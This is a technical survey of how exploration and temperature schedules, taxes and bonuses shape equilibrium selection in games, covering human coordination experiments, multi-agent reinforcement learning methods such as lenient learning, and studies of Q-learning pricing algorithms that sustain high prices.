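At a tax of 38%, the path crosses a fold from one layer of the QRE surface to another. The players' pre-tax payoffs rise at every step, including those that raise the tax. A player can gain from a higher tax in this game because the other player responds to the change in behaviour.

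The difficulty for Q-learners is that the starting point is an unstable QRE. After any small disturbance, untaxed learners would leave it and settle near one of the pure equilibria, where they lose almost nothing, so they would not need the tax. Wolpert and colleagues expect that some paths with hysteresis are stable throughout in any model of learning.

In the game where Yang and colleagues heat and cool agent 1, the tax version is an 80% tax on agent 1 alone, which the designer later removes. With the agents kept at their original temperatures of 1 and 2, agent 1's payoff rises from 4.2 to 7.3, but agent 2's falls from 3.3 to 1.5.

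### Who chooses the path?

Wolpert and colleagues compare three ways of setting the taxes one small step at a time, without planning further ahead. Under "anarchy", each player adjusts their own tax in the direction that raises their own payoff, assuming the other player's tax stays the same. Under "socialism", a regulator chooses the step that most increases the sum of the payoffs. In the "market", the players bargain over each step and agree on the one that maximizes the product of their two gains. This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction of what bargainers will agree on.

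Wolpert and colleagues added up the collective payoff along each path from two different starting points, giving later payoffs less weight. Anarchy always did worst. Whether the regulator or bargaining did better depended on how much weight the future received, but the article is inconsistent about how. According to its introduction, the regulator does better in the near term and bargaining does better in the long term. The results section and the 2010 version state the opposite. The introduction is right at least about the first step, because the regulator chooses the step with the largest immediate gain in collective payoff.

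A planner who looks further ahead can use paths on which someone loses at first. Wolpert and colleagues give an example in the ordinary Battle of the Sexes, where the row and column players earn 2 and 1 at one equilibrium, 1 and 2 at the other, and nothing if they fail to match. The path starts near the mixed equilibrium and ends near the column player's preferred one. The column player's payoff rises throughout, while the row player's falls before it rises. At a temperature of 0.25, the path raises the row player's payoff from 0.70 to 0.98 and the column player's from 0.70 to 1.96.

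The row player may therefore demand compensation. Wolpert and colleagues suggest a subsidy financed by a bond, which both players repay at the end. Even if the players agree on the whole path in advance, they may want to abandon it partway through because their bargaining positions change.

### Paying for one action

A proportional tax acts like exploration and has the same limits, so it cannot move hunters from hare to stag. A bonus for one action can move them, because it changes which action is better.

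Suppose a designer adds $b$ to a hunter's payoff whenever the hunter chooses stag. The payoff advantage of stag becomes $2.5y - 1.5 + b$, where $y$ is the probability that the partner hunts stag. At a temperature of 0.1, the hare QRE disappears once $b$ exceeds about 1.08, and both hunters move to stag. They stay there after the bonus ends. To move them back to hare, the designer would have to subtract more than about 0.58 from the payoff for hunting stag. When $b$ is between about $-0.58$ and $1.08$, the outcome depends on history.

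*The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Romero, 2011) tested this kind of payoff change on people, using a minimum-effort game, which resembles a Stag Hunt with more than two players. Each player chooses high effort, 6, or low effort, 1.5. A player earns the lowest effort in the group minus a cost $c$ for each unit of their own effort. In groups of four with $c = 0.5$, the payoffs are as follows:

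| Own effort | All three others choose high | At least one other chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| High | $3.00 | −$1.50 |
| Low | $0.75 | $0.75 |

High effort is worth choosing only if there is a more than 50% chance that all three other players choose it. If they choose independently, each must choose it with a probability of at least 79%. At any cost between 0 and 1, everyone choosing high effort and everyone choosing low effort are both Nash equilibria. If the cost is below 0, high effort is better whatever the others do, and if it is above 1, low effort is always better.

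Romero derives a condition for hysteresis from the QRE in which all $N$ players choose high effort with the same probability. In terms of temperature, it is

$$T < (e_H - e_L)\Big(\frac{N-1}{N}\Big)^N$$

where $e_H$ and $e_L$ are the two effort levels. When this holds, the QRE form an S-shaped curve as the cost changes, with a fold at each end of the range where two stable outcomes exist. The prediction also assumes that players are at a QRE and follow it for as long as it continues.

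For Romero's groups of four, the condition holds when the temperature is below about $1.42. Larger groups meet it more easily. However, the condition guarantees two stable outcomes only at some costs. Solving the same equations for a cost of 0.5 shows that both exist only if the temperature is below about $0.55.

### Sixty rounds of changing costs

Romero divided 128 students into 32 groups of four, which stayed together for 60 rounds. For half the groups, the cost started at −0.05, rose gradually to 1.05 and fell back again. For the other half, it started at 1.05, fell to −0.05 and rose again. After each round, the students learned whether everyone in their group had chosen high effort, but not how many had. Each group played three rounds at a cost of 0.5 while the cost was rising and three while it was falling.

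| Cost at the start | Direction at 0.5 | Subjects choosing high | Groups in which everyone chose high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Rising, first pass | 88% | 85% |
| Low | Falling, second pass | 71% | 56% |
| High | Falling, first pass | 35% | 13% |
| High | Rising, second pass | 72% | 69% |

On the first pass, groups facing the same payoffs succeeded 85% of the time if the cost had risen to 0.5 and 13% of the time if it had fallen to 0.5. The temporary cut in cost then raised the success rate of the second set to 69%.

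Romero gave each group a score from 0 to 3 for its three rounds at a cost of 0.5, and compared the scores with one-tailed rank-sum tests. The difference between the two sets of groups on the first pass (p = 0.000085) and the improvement after the temporary cut in cost (p = 0.0016) are both very unlikely to be chance. The decline after a temporary rise in cost is less certain (p = 0.045). The last two tests compare each group with itself but treat the scores as coming from different groups. Romero (2015), the published version, has the same main result.

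One difference in the table does not fit the theory. When the cost fell to 0.5, all the groups had just come from a cost of 1.05, where low effort is always better. If they had followed the QRE, their earlier history would no longer have mattered. But groups that had started at a low cost unanimously chose high effort 56% of the time, compared with 13% for the other groups.

In the groups that started at a low cost, 66% of subjects chose high effort even at a cost of 0.99. High effort would earn them $0.06 if everyone else chose it too and lose them $4.44 if anyone did not, while low effort guaranteed about $0.02. These groups may have expected to succeed again because they had succeeded before, or their time at high cost may have been too short to change their habits.

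### A bonus as a signal

People can also respond to a payoff change before it affects what they earn. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2004) put subjects into "firms" of four employees for 30 rounds. Each employee chose to spend 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours on a task representing hard work. Each employee earned 200 experimental pesetas, minus 5 for each hour they spent, plus a bonus rate multiplied by the lowest number of hours anyone in the firm spent.

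The bonus rate was 6 for the first ten rounds. By round 10, the minimum number of hours was zero in 45 of the 58 firms. The rate then rose to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 firms, and 33 of these had a higher minimum in round 20 than in round 10. The minimum stayed roughly the same on average in firms whose rate did not change.

Larger increases did not work better. Among firms that had been stuck at zero, all four employees reached 40 hours in 8 of the 14 firms whose rate rose to 8 or 10, but in only 7 of the 24 whose rate rose to 14. In other firms, Brandts and Cooper waited ten more rounds before raising the rate to 14, which made the increase slightly less effective.

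Some of the gains remained after the bonus rate was cut. The rate went from 14 back to 6 in ten firms, eight of which had a minimum effort above zero just before the cut. Two of the eight stayed at 40 hours, two dipped and recovered, and four settled at a lower level. Average effort fell sharply but stayed above its original level. The abstract of the published version (2006) reports that cuts in incentives had little effect, which fits the firms whose rate fell only to 10 better than those whose rate fell to 6.

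A higher bonus rate makes extra effort less risky. At a rate of 6, working 10 hours instead of none pays off for an employee only if each of the other three is at least 94% likely to do the same. At a rate of 14, this falls to 71%. But everyone working zero hours is an equilibrium at both rates, so the higher bonus does not force the firm out of it.

The bonus also does not affect anyone's pay while the lowest number of hours is zero, so an employee who works 10 hours alone earns 150 at any bonus rate. A simple learner that used only its own past rewards would not respond to the increase until everyone in the firm happened to work at the same time. The human subjects knew about it because they saw an announcement and a new payoff table.

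Brandts and Cooper therefore interpret the bonus increase as a signal that everyone should try harder now. They fitted a QRE model to the early rounds, and it predicted a much smaller rise in effort than they observed. They also simulated a learning model in which some agents looked one round ahead. The simulated agents' effort rose with the bonus and then fell again, whereas many real employees who had not raised their effort at first later followed those who had.

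### Growing a group

Changing the number of players can have a similar effect to changing the payoffs, because high effort is riskier when more people must choose it. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, used a minimum-effort game with seven effort levels. Each player earned $0.90 if everyone chose the highest level and $0.30 if everyone chose the lowest. In all five groups that started with twelve people, the minimum effort fell to the lowest level.

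In nine other sessions, Weber started with two people and gradually added others until there were twelve. The newcomers had seen the minimum in every earlier round, and everyone knew this. Three groups kept the highest level as they grew to twelve and for at least two rounds at that size. Two more kept a minimum of at least 3 for two or more rounds, and the other four fell to the lowest level.

In three further sessions, the newcomers had not seen the earlier rounds. All three groups fell to the lowest level by the time they had eight members. The founding pairs had coordinated well in these sessions too, so a group's past success helped only if the newcomers knew about it.

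The number of sessions is small. When Weber treats each session as one observation, the one-tailed p-value is about 0.1 for the comparison with groups that started large and 0.07 for the comparison with uninformed newcomers. Tests on individual choices give much smaller p-values, but they do not account for the influence that people in the same session have on one another.

The speed of growth may also matter. Weber describes a related experiment in which four subjects acted as managers and decided when to add people to their groups. All four initially added people too quickly, and the minimum fell. Two then started again, grew their groups more slowly and reached twelve people with minimums of 6 and 7.

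### A direct test of the tax

Romero, and Brandts and Cooper, changed the payoffs of some actions relative to others, which can have effects that exploration cannot. None of these experiments changed how randomly people chose. The subjects could also plan ahead, interpret an announcement and remember earlier success, so their behaviour is weak evidence about learners that only update Q-values.

A closer test would scale all of a player's payoffs by the same factor. Wolpert and colleagues outline one in which many people play anonymously against randomly chosen partners, so that they treat each game separately. The experimenters would estimate each person's temperature from their choices, then change the tax rates slightly after every fixed number of games. To start participants at the poor equilibrium, they could first match them with computer players that act as opponents would at that equilibrium,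 and later replace the computers with people.

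## Does this happen in learners trained from samples?

Most of the selection results so far describe learners that respond to average payoffs, and even the simulated learners of Leonardos and Piliouras received average updates. An ordinary learning program receives one reward at a time, based on the action it took and the actions its partners happened to take. Experiments going back to 1998 show that exploration can lead such programs away from the best equilibrium. There is much less evidence on whether the order of exploration matters, because hardly any of these experiments vary it.

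### What the averages leave out

A sampled Q-value fluctuates even when nothing in the game changes. If a hunter's partner in the Stag Hunt chooses stag 90% of the time, stag pays either 3 or 0 and averages 2.7. The hunter's estimate varies around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.2 at a learning rate of 0.1, and about 0.06 at a learning rate of 0.01. Hare is worth 0.75 less than stag here, so the noise rarely matters, but it can decide the outcome when two actions have nearly equal estimated values.

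*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) gives a simple example in which two agents earn 10 if their actions match and nothing otherwise. Under the averaged equation, agents that start by choosing each action with equal probability would do so forever. The agents trained from samples settled on one of the two equilibria, reaching each in about half of the 100 trials.

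Sampled learners also update some actions' values more often than others. At the stag QRE for a temperature of 0.1, a hunter tries hare about once in 22,000 rounds, so its estimate for hare can be badly out of date. Carissimo and colleagues gave their simulated drivers a separate learning rate for the routes they had not taken. When this rate equalled the ordinary learning rate, all Q-values moved together, which could completely remove the cycles in travel costs.

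Agents can retain mistakes about actions they rarely try. In *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026) trained pairs of agents for two million rounds in a game where each could veto the other's proposals. The pairs often agreed, but in many of them one agent could have gained by departing from its learned strategy. The paper links these missed gains to situations the agents rarely tested.

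The averaged equations can still be accurate if learning is slow enough. Geng and colleagues compared sampled actor-critic agents with their averaged equations in a version of Matching Pennies that switches between two states. Without exploration, the two stayed close when the agents gave future rewards little or moderate weight. At a weight of 0.95, the paths agreed at first and then separated, because the dynamics are chaotic and small differences grow. This was a favourable test for the equations, since the agents adjusted their strategies 100,000 times more slowly than their value estimates.

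In the equations, every agent also has its own strategy. But in many large systems, all agents share one neural network, so each agent's experience changes how the others behave.

### Why the best action looks bad

Claus and Boutilier introduced two games that researchers still use as tests. In the climbing game, both agents receive the payoff in the table.

| | Agent 2 takes a | Agent 2 takes b | Agent 2 takes c |
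|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 takes b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 takes c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both agents to take *a*, but both taking *b* is also an equilibrium. While the agents explore, each evaluates its actions against a partner that acts almost at random.

| Action | Agent 1's average payoff | Agent 2's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| a | −6.3 | −6.3 |
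| b | −5.7 | −7.7 |
| c | 1.7 | 3.7 |

Action c looks best to both agents because it never leads to the penalty of −30. If the partner divides its other choices equally between b and c, then a has a higher expected payoff than c for agent 1 only when the partner takes a more than 61% of the time, and for agent 2 only when the partner does so more than 65% of the time. These thresholds are close to the 60% threshold in the Stag Hunt, although the agents here have no conflict of interest.

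Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, call this problem relative overgeneralization. Agents prefer a worse equilibrium because its actions do better when paired with arbitrary actions by the other agents. According to Wei and Luke, when all agents share one reward, this can occur only if each agent has at least three actions.

The QRE equations show what slow cooling does to averaged learners in this game.

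| Temperature | Agent 1's most likely action | Agent 2's most likely action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | c, 45% | c, 57% |
| 5 | b, 66% | c, 57% |
| 1 | b, 99.5% | b, 73% |

Once both agents mostly avoid a, agent 1 can earn 6 instead of 5 by taking b. Agent 2 then does better with b too, and they end up earning 7. Claus and Boutilier's sampled agents followed the same sequence. They started at a temperature of 10,000 and first settled on c. Then one moved to b, the other followed, and they stayed there.

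Letting the agents see each other's actions did not help much. An agent that sees its partner's actions can learn that the pair earns 11 when both take a. But when it chooses an action, it weights that payoff by how often its partner has taken a, so its estimate of a's value is nearly the same as that of an agent that sees only rewards.

Claus and Boutilier also give conditions under which play settles at an equilibrium with near certainty. The learning rate must fall at a suitable speed, and each agent must keep trying every action while its overall exploration fades to zero. These conditions do not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Fading exploration also slows learning, because an agent discovers a better reply only by trying it while its partner repeats the same action, and these trials become rarer.

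The other test, the penalty game, has two optimal outcomes. The agents receive 10 if both take a or both take c, and 2 if both take b. If one takes a and the other takes c, they receive a penalty $k \le 0$. Any other combination gives 0. Against a partner who chooses uniformly at random, a and c average $(10+k)/3$ and b averages 2/3, so b has the highest average when $k$ is below −8. Claus and Boutilier found that larger penalties made an optimal outcome less likely.

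Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat later tested ordinary Q-learners in *A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games*. The learners reached the best outcome in 12% of 500 trials of the climbing game and in 64% of trials of the penalty game with $k=-100$. Averaged learners that cooled slowly from a high temperature would never reach that outcome in either game. Sampling luck may explain some of the Q-learners' successes. But Matignon and colleagues picked the exploration method that worked best for each algorithm, so some agents may have succeeded because they explored less.

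The size of each learning step also matters. Suppose both agents have settled on action a in the climbing game, and one keeps exploring 10% of the time. The other agent then earns 9.3 on average from a. At a learning rate of 0.1, a single penalty of −30 cuts that agent's estimate of a's value from 9.3 to 5.3, and a second penalty immediately after cuts it to 1.8. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first penalty only lowers the estimate to 8.9. The smooth equation leaves out these sudden drops, so it can make an equilibrium look safer than it is for a fast learner.

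### Ignoring a partner's mistakes

An agent cannot stop its partner from exploring, but it can change how it counts the resulting rewards. Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed an extreme version in 2000, in which each agent remembers only the highest reward each action has produced. This always worked in Matignon and colleagues' tests on the climbing and penalty games, but it fails when the rewards are noisy. In a partly random climbing game, where taking b together gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, the agents found the best outcome in only 7% of trials, because they remembered the 14 and ignored the 0s, so b looked better than the best outcome, which gives 11.

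Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, used a less extreme rule, the frequency heuristic. Each agent scores an action by

$$E(a) = Q(a) + c\,F(a)\,R_{max}(a)$$

where $R_{max}(a)$ is the highest reward the action has produced so far, $F(a)$ is the share of its uses that produced this reward, and $c$ is a weight. The agent then applies softmax to these scores instead of to the Q-values.

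In one of Matignon and colleagues' runs, the weight is 10 and the temperature starts at 500 and falls exponentially towards 1. While the temperature is high, both agents choose almost at random, so each action produces its highest reward about a third of the time. This gives the following scores in the climbing game.

| Action | Agent 1's score | Agent 2's score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 30.3 | 30.3 |
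| b | 17.7 | 15.7 |
| c | 18.3 | 23.7 |

Both agents now favour a, and as the temperature falls they choose it more often. Each choice of a is then more likely to yield 11, which raises its score further. By the same calculation, the weight must be above 6 for both agents to favour a at the start.

Kapetanakis and Kudenko report that agents almost always reached the best joint action with this method, and Matignon and colleagues found that it succeeded 100% of the time in the climbing game. But its success depended on the exploration schedule. With a constant 10% rate of random actions, the agents succeeded only 23% of the time.

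Matignon and colleagues traced the failures to how the rule counts successes. An agent may take $a$ hundreds of times before its partner also takes $a$. The first reward of 11 then counts as one success in hundreds of attempts, so $F(a)$ drops almost to zero just as the agent discovers how good $a$ can be. They changed the rule so that $F(a)$ returns to 1 whenever an action produces a new highest reward. With this change, agents with constant exploration succeeded every time. Much of the apparent need for annealing had therefore come from a detail of the algorithm.

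In lenient learning, each agent instead ignores most low rewards early on, when its partner is probably exploring, and ignores fewer of them later. *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* (Panait, Sullivan and Luke, 2013), a revised version of a 2005 report, describes the method. Every action has its own temperature, which starts at 500 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent takes that action. The agent chooses actions by softmax, using the lowest of these temperatures.

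After each reward, the agent compares it with its current estimate for the action. If the reward is at least as high, the agent always updates the estimate. If it is lower, the agent updates only with probability

$$0.01 + 2.5^{-2T_a}$$

where $T_a$ is the action's temperature. For the first thousand or so uses of an action, the agent ignores about 99% of the low rewards. After about 1,240 uses the temperature reaches 1 and the agent counts 17% of them, and after about 1,700 uses it counts 84%.

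The separate temperatures help most in a version of the climbing game where all the important rewards are random. The agents get 10 or 12 when both take *a*, and 14 or 0 when both take *b*. At first they come to believe that *b* is worth 14, so they take it often and its temperature falls first. They then start to count the zeros, and their estimate for *b* drops. Because they have taken *a* less often, they still ignore most penalties for it, and both switch to *a*. By the time they count all the rewards for *a*, they rarely miscoordinate.

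The frequency heuristic does badly in this version. Even when the agents coordinate perfectly, a weight of 10 gives a score of 71 for a and 77 for b, because each action produces its highest reward half the time, and that reward is 12 for a and 14 for b.

| Game | Q-learning | Frequency heuristic | Lenient learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 12% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Penalty | 64% | 100% | 100% |
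| Climbing, one random reward | not given | 100% | 99.9% |
| Climbing, fully random | not given | 21% | 93.5% |

The comparison is rough because the lenient learning results come from Panait and colleagues and the others from Matignon and colleagues. Panait and colleagues trained for 7,500 rounds instead of 5,000 and used a penalty of −10 instead of −100, and their fully random game has slightly different payoffs. They also tested the frequency heuristic on that game, and it succeeded in about 40% of runs, still far below lenient learning.

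In ordinary softmax learning, the temperature controls only how the agent chooses actions. In lenient learning, it also controls which rewards the agent learns from, and this is why a high initial temperature helps the agents find the best equilibrium.

Later researchers extended the idea to neural networks and to games with changing states. Wei and Luke's version ranked first more often than any other method they compared. According to *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), slower cooling would keep agents lenient for longer, but it would also make them too optimistic when outcomes are random, and it would delay convergence if the same temperature controlled their choice of actions. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the resulting dilemma, in which lucky rewards can mislead lenient agents, but agents that average their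 rewards may return to relative overgeneralization.

The original problem persists in modern deep learning. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) turned both games into benchmarks with 25 rounds per episode, so a perfect score is 275 in the climbing game and 250 in the penalty game. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), three comparison methods scored between 150 and 175 in the climbing game, or 6 to 7 per round. In the penalty game, all three scored 250 with no penalty, but with penalties of −25 or worse they scored 50, the score agents get by always taking b. An optimistic method, which gives less weight to bad outcomes, got the perfect score every time.

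More exploration can help deep learners. *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that agents with too low a temperature settle at a poor equilibrium because they explore too little, and that a moderate temperature works better. The paper compares temperature levels, so it does not test the effect of the path.

### Nine hundred agents with one network

*How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment on annealing and cooperation. Weng and Lee placed 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid, where each repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. If only one cooperates, the defector earns $1+D$ and the cooperator loses $D$. They varied $D$ from 0.10 to 0.40.

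Defection earns a higher reward in any single round, whatever the neighbour does. But the agents could respond to their neighbours' last actions and weighted future rewards by 0.99, so cooperation could in principle be worthwhile.

All 900 agents used the same deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action from what an agent observes. Each agent observed only its own last action and those of its four neighbours. The agents stored their experiences in a shared memory of 90,000 entries, enough for the last 100 rounds, and the network learned from random samples of it.

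The agents chose actions by softmax, with a temperature that fell linearly over 95,000 training rounds. Weng and Lee then switched learning off and measured cooperation for 5,000 rounds at a temperature of 0.10, repeating each setting with 30 random seeds. Because every group was tested at the same temperature, differences in cooperation reflect what the network had learned rather than how randomly the agents were acting.

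Cooperation fell steadily as early exploration increased, and it fell further when $D$ was larger. At $D=0.25$, it remained relatively high when the average temperature in the first half of training was 0.2 or lower, and declined sharply above that. Grids of 1,600 and 2,500 agents gave similar results.

The network's value estimates changed in the same direction. With more exploration, the average gap between the values of cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero, although the values stayed stable. At a temperature of 0.10, agents with no gap would cooperate half the time. The shrinking gap is therefore better evidence that the network no longer distinguishes between the two actions than that it has firmly learned to defect.

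Weng and Lee attribute the collapse to sharing. Exploration by one agent disturbs its neighbours, and the common memory spreads the disturbances to all agents. The same observation can also mean different things at different times. Four cooperating neighbours may indicate stable cooperation early in training but a temporary accident among defectors later, and the network cannot distinguish the two cases.

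To test this explanation, they randomly divided the agents into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. For each level of exploration, they recorded the largest $D$ at which cooperation stayed above a chosen cut-off. With one network, this value fell steadily as exploration increased, but with ten it fell at first and then partly recovered.

The groups cooperated much less than the single network to begin with, so Weng and Lee used a cut-off of 15% for the groups and 55% for the single network. Grouping made cooperation less sensitive to strong exploration, but the trend in the thresholds does not show that grouping produced more cooperation overall.

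Results were better when the agents could observe both the current temperature and how far training had progressed. Cooperation then stayed stable and rose slightly as exploration increased. The temperature signal alone helped a little at low and moderate exploration but made results worse at high exploration, and the progress signal alone helped only in a narrow middle range.

The effect of the interaction network is less clear. According to the abstract, random networks eliminate cooperation, but in the detailed results, a random network where every agent has four neighbours behaves almost exactly like the grid. Only the small-world network, which includes some long-distance links, has low cooperation at every exploration level.

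Do these results show path dependence? Weng and Lee summarise each schedule by a single number, $B$, the mean temperature over the first half of annealing. For a straight line from $T_{start}$ to $T_{end}$,

$$B \approx \frac{3T_{start}+T_{end}}{4}$$

If the final temperature is 0.1, for example, raising $B$ from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the starting temperature from 0.23 to 0.5 and the mean temperature from 0.17 to 0.30, and makes cooling three times as fast. Because all three change together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Two schedules could also have the same $B$ but be hottest at different times.

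The schedule also lasted for all of training, so the agents had no time to learn at the final temperature. Agents with hotter schedules spent less time at low temperatures, and their networks may not have finished adjusting to them. If so, more training at the end would restore cooperation. To show that the agents had reached a different lasting outcome, an experimenter would have to hold the final temperature until behaviour stopped changing.

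### What exploration makes agents forget

Exploration can also help cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Geng and colleagues described earlier, the defecting equilibrium exists at an exploration rate of 0.5 but not at 1.5.

Their explanation is that exploration makes agents forget. If $z$ is an agent's preference between two actions, measured in log-odds, and $D(u)$ is the difference in value between them at time $u$, then at a constant exploration rate $\eta$

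$$z(t) = e^{-\eta t}z(0) + \int_0^t e^{-\eta(t-u)}D(u)\,du$$

The first term is what remains of the initial preference, and the integral adds up what the agent has learned since, giving less weight to older experience. Without exploration, neither the initial preference nor older experience fades, so an early run of success with defection can influence the agent indefinitely. With exploration, agents keep a preference for an action only if it continues to be worth more than the alternatives.

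Geng and colleagues held exploration constant within each run, so they did not test annealing. Replacing $\eta t$ with the total exploration up to time $t$ extends the formula to a changing rate. Two schedules with the same total then erase the same share of the agents' initial preferences. But a burst of exploration at the end weakens almost everything the agents have learned, while a burst at the start does not weaken what they learn afterward. The timing of exploration could therefore affect the outcome even when the total and the final rate are the same.

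### How to test the order of exploration

A direct test would give sampled learners the same final exploration rate and the same total exploration, and change only the order of the exploration rates. Searches found no such experiment, although several come close. *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces exploration as the team's reward improves, so the schedule depends on the agents' performance. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics of Network Vaccination and Hysteresis* finds path dependence in Q-learners, but it changes the cost of vaccination rather than exploration.

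Panait and colleagues came close to testing this with a different kind of learner. Their agents evolved populations of actions and scored each action by its best result with several partner actions, so using more partner actions made an agent more lenient. Every run was limited to 17,600 evaluations. Starting with ten partner actions and then dropping to two beat every fixed number from one to ten in three of five problems. The researchers did not try the reverse order, and total lenience differed between runs.

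The Stag Hunt offers a simple test of whether the order of temperatures matters. Suppose both hunters start with a Q-value for stag 0.075 higher than for hare and learn at a rate of 0.01. The two schedules below use the same temperatures for the same lengths of time and end at the same temperature.

| Stage | Early exploration | Late exploration |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 updates | 0.3 | 0.1 |
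| Next 1,000 updates | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Last 1,000 updates | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Outcome predicted from averages | hare | stag |

At a temperature of 0.3, stag's small initial lead makes each hunter choose stag only 56% of the time, so hare is the better reply and the lead disappears. At 0.1, the same lead makes them choose stag 68% of the time, so stag is the better reply and they settle on it. Once they have settled on stag, a temperature of 0.3 is too low to dislodge them.

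Sampling would blur this contrast. At a learning rate of 0.01, noise in the estimate for stag has a standard deviation of about 0.1 at the start, larger than the initial lead, so an experimenter would need hundreds of runs per schedule. The experimenter should also repeat the runs at lower learning rates, with proportionally longer stages. At a rate of 0.0001, the noise falls to about 0.01. If the averaged theory is right, the share of runs that end at hare should approach 100% with early exploration and 0% with late exploration as the learning rate falls.

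A version with separate temperatures could use the game of Yang and colleagues in which one equilibrium pays 10 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2, and the other pays 5 and 4. Each agent's temperature stays at 0.5 except during one period of exploration, when it is 8 for agent 1 and 5 for agent 2. If these periods are long enough and do not overlap, the averaged equations predict that both agents end up at the equilibrium preferred by the agent who explored first. The collective payoff is about 12 if agent 1 explores first and about 9 if agent 2 does, although each agent explores the same amount in both cases.

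Ordinary Q-learning could prevent this switch because it updates only the estimate for the action taken. When both agents have settled on action 2, agent 1 tries action 1 only about once in 22,000 rounds. Its estimate for action 1 may stay outdated for a very long time after agent 2 has started exploring and action 1 has become worthwhile. Running each schedule with both ordinary Q-learning and a version that updates every action would show whether outdated estimates prevent the switch.

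When agents share a network and a temperature, as in Weng and Lee's experiment, only the Stag Hunt type of schedule is possible. The experimenter would reorder the same temperatures, then train at the final temperature until cooperation stopped changing.

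## How does the decay of exploration affect pricing algorithms?

Sellers who keep their prices high raise their collective payoff at their customers' expense. In the games discussed so far, nobody outside the game was affected. Economists have used Q-learning to study whether pricing programs could learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. In the best-known simulations, the sellers start with random prices and their exploration decays to zero.

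### Two sellers who learn to charge more

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two sellers of similar products, each with a cost of 1 per unit. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each charges 1.47 and earns 0.223. If they maximised their joint profit like a monopolist, each would charge 1.93 and earn 0.338. The sellers choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the monopoly price.

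Each seller remembers both prices from the previous period, so it can respond to a price cut. With 225 possible pairs of past prices and 15 possible responses, it stores 3,375 Q-values. It counts profit in the next period as worth 95% of profit now. Exploration is epsilon-greedy, at a rate of

$$\epsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$$

where $\beta$ is the decay rate. In the main example, $\beta$ is four millionths, so the exploration rate halves about every 173,000 periods. Each Q-value then receives about 20 updates from random exploration alone.

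Calvano and colleagues measure the result by the profit gain,

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi-\pi_N}{\pi_M-\pi_N}$$

where $\pi$ is a seller's average profit after learning has settled, $\pi_N$ is the competitive profit and $\pi_M$ is the monopoly profit. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and decay rate, with 1,000 sessions each. The average gain was between 70% and 90% across the whole range, although the slowest decay gave each Q-value about a hundred times as many random updates as the fastest. The gain tended to be largest when the learning rate was low and exploration faded slowly, but taking either too far reduced it.

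The decay rate had a clearer effect on whether the sellers' strategies were best responses to each other. With fast decay, they often weren't. In the main example, the strategies were best responses in about half the sessions.

Outcomes also varied between sessions with the same exploration schedule. In the main example, 28% of sessions ended with both sellers charging the same constant price and 37% with the sellers charging different constant prices. In the rest, prices cycled. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new partners and switched exploration off, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a seller had learned was specific to its old partner. The gain then recovered to slightly below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Switching exploration back on restored the original level.

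With three sellers, the gain fell to 64%. Part of this drop came from keeping the same schedule while the number of Q-values grew to about 50,000. When exploration faded more slowly and the learning rate was lower, their gain reached nearly 75%.

### Punishment or missed opportunities?

Economists usually call high prices collusive only when sellers sustain them by punishing price cuts. But prices could also stay high because exploration ended before the sellers discovered that undercutting is profitable.

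Calvano and colleagues tested for punishment by forcing one seller to cut its price for a single period after learning had settled. On average, the other seller then cut its price too, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. For example, if both had been charging 1.78, the other seller dropped to about 1.54. The forced cut lowered the first seller's total profit in more than 95% of cases.

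High prices also mostly disappeared when punishment could not work. Sellers without memory had only modest gains. Sellers with memory who valued the next period's profit at 35% of the current period's had a gain of 16%, though the spacing of the price grid alone could produce a gain of about 12%.

Other simulations found high prices even when the algorithms had no memory. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated algorithms that operate batteries and argued that the algorithms' seemingly collusive behaviour could come from imperfect exploration instead of sophisticated strategy. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves a lower bound on the probability of high prices in a pricing game with any number of Q-learners and a limited period of exploration. Once exploration ends, the sellers' prices stay fixed.

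Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found high prices among pricing algorithms that had no memory or optimized only for current profit. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) traces this result to how those algorithms explored. They always chose the price with the highest Q-value, but all their Q-values started far too high. Each price they tried earned less than its Q-value, so they switched to another until the estimates matched what they earned.

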